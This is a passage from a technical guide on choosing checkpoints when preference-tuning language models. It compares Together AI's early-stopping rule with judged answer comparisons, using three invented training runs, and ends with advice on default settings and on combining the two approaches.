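Together AI's early-stopping rule is for developers who don't know how many epochs a run needs and don't want to pay for steps that bring no improvement. The rule requires only a validation file and a few settings, while the six checks require several hours of work and a judge. The three invented runs show what a developer would lose by relying on the rule.

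In run A, the rule would stop training soon after the loss began to rise and return a checkpoint close to the early one, which is the right choice. In run B, it would also return an early checkpoint and miss a 3-point gain, though that gain may not be real. In run C, the loss is still falling, so the rule would let training continue and return a late checkpoint with a lower win rate. This error is the most serious of the three outcomes, and it can't be detected from the loss curve.

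The rule is adequate when the main danger is memorization and the loss is close to what the developers care about. Both are most likely when each prompt has only a few possible answers, as in classification. Chang and colleagues cite evidence from small classifiers in favour of selecting by loss. Even in classification, the choice of validation measure matters. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of checkpoint selection in general machine learning, notes that developers who use early stopping are in effect choosing the model by its validation measure, and that training losses may not match the task's own measure. For free text, the rule is safest in a short run that keeps the model strongly constrained to stay close to the reference model, because the published comparisons found the best agreement between loss and answer quality under those conditions.

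The default early-stopping settings should also be checked when the validation set is small. Together AI's default minimum improvement is zero, so any decrease in the loss resets the count of evaluations without progress, even though a decrease of 0.005 on 150 pairs is probably noise. Developers can raise the minimum to stop sooner, or allow more evaluations without progress if they want later checkpoints to compare. If they have added an SFT term, they should also check whether the loss that controls stopping includes it.

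OpenAI's example instead fixes the run at two epochs, uses a beta of 0.1 and compares generated answers before and after training. The comparison would detect a drop like the one in run C if the test set were large enough, but it wouldn't show which step caused it.

Developers can combine the two approaches by letting the stopping rule limit the length of the run, saving intermediate checkpoints, and judging answers from three of them before choosing one. If the answers are about equally good, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is a reasonable choice. If that checkpoint's answers are clearly worse than those from an earlier one, the developers should keep the earlier checkpoint and use the other checks to find out why.
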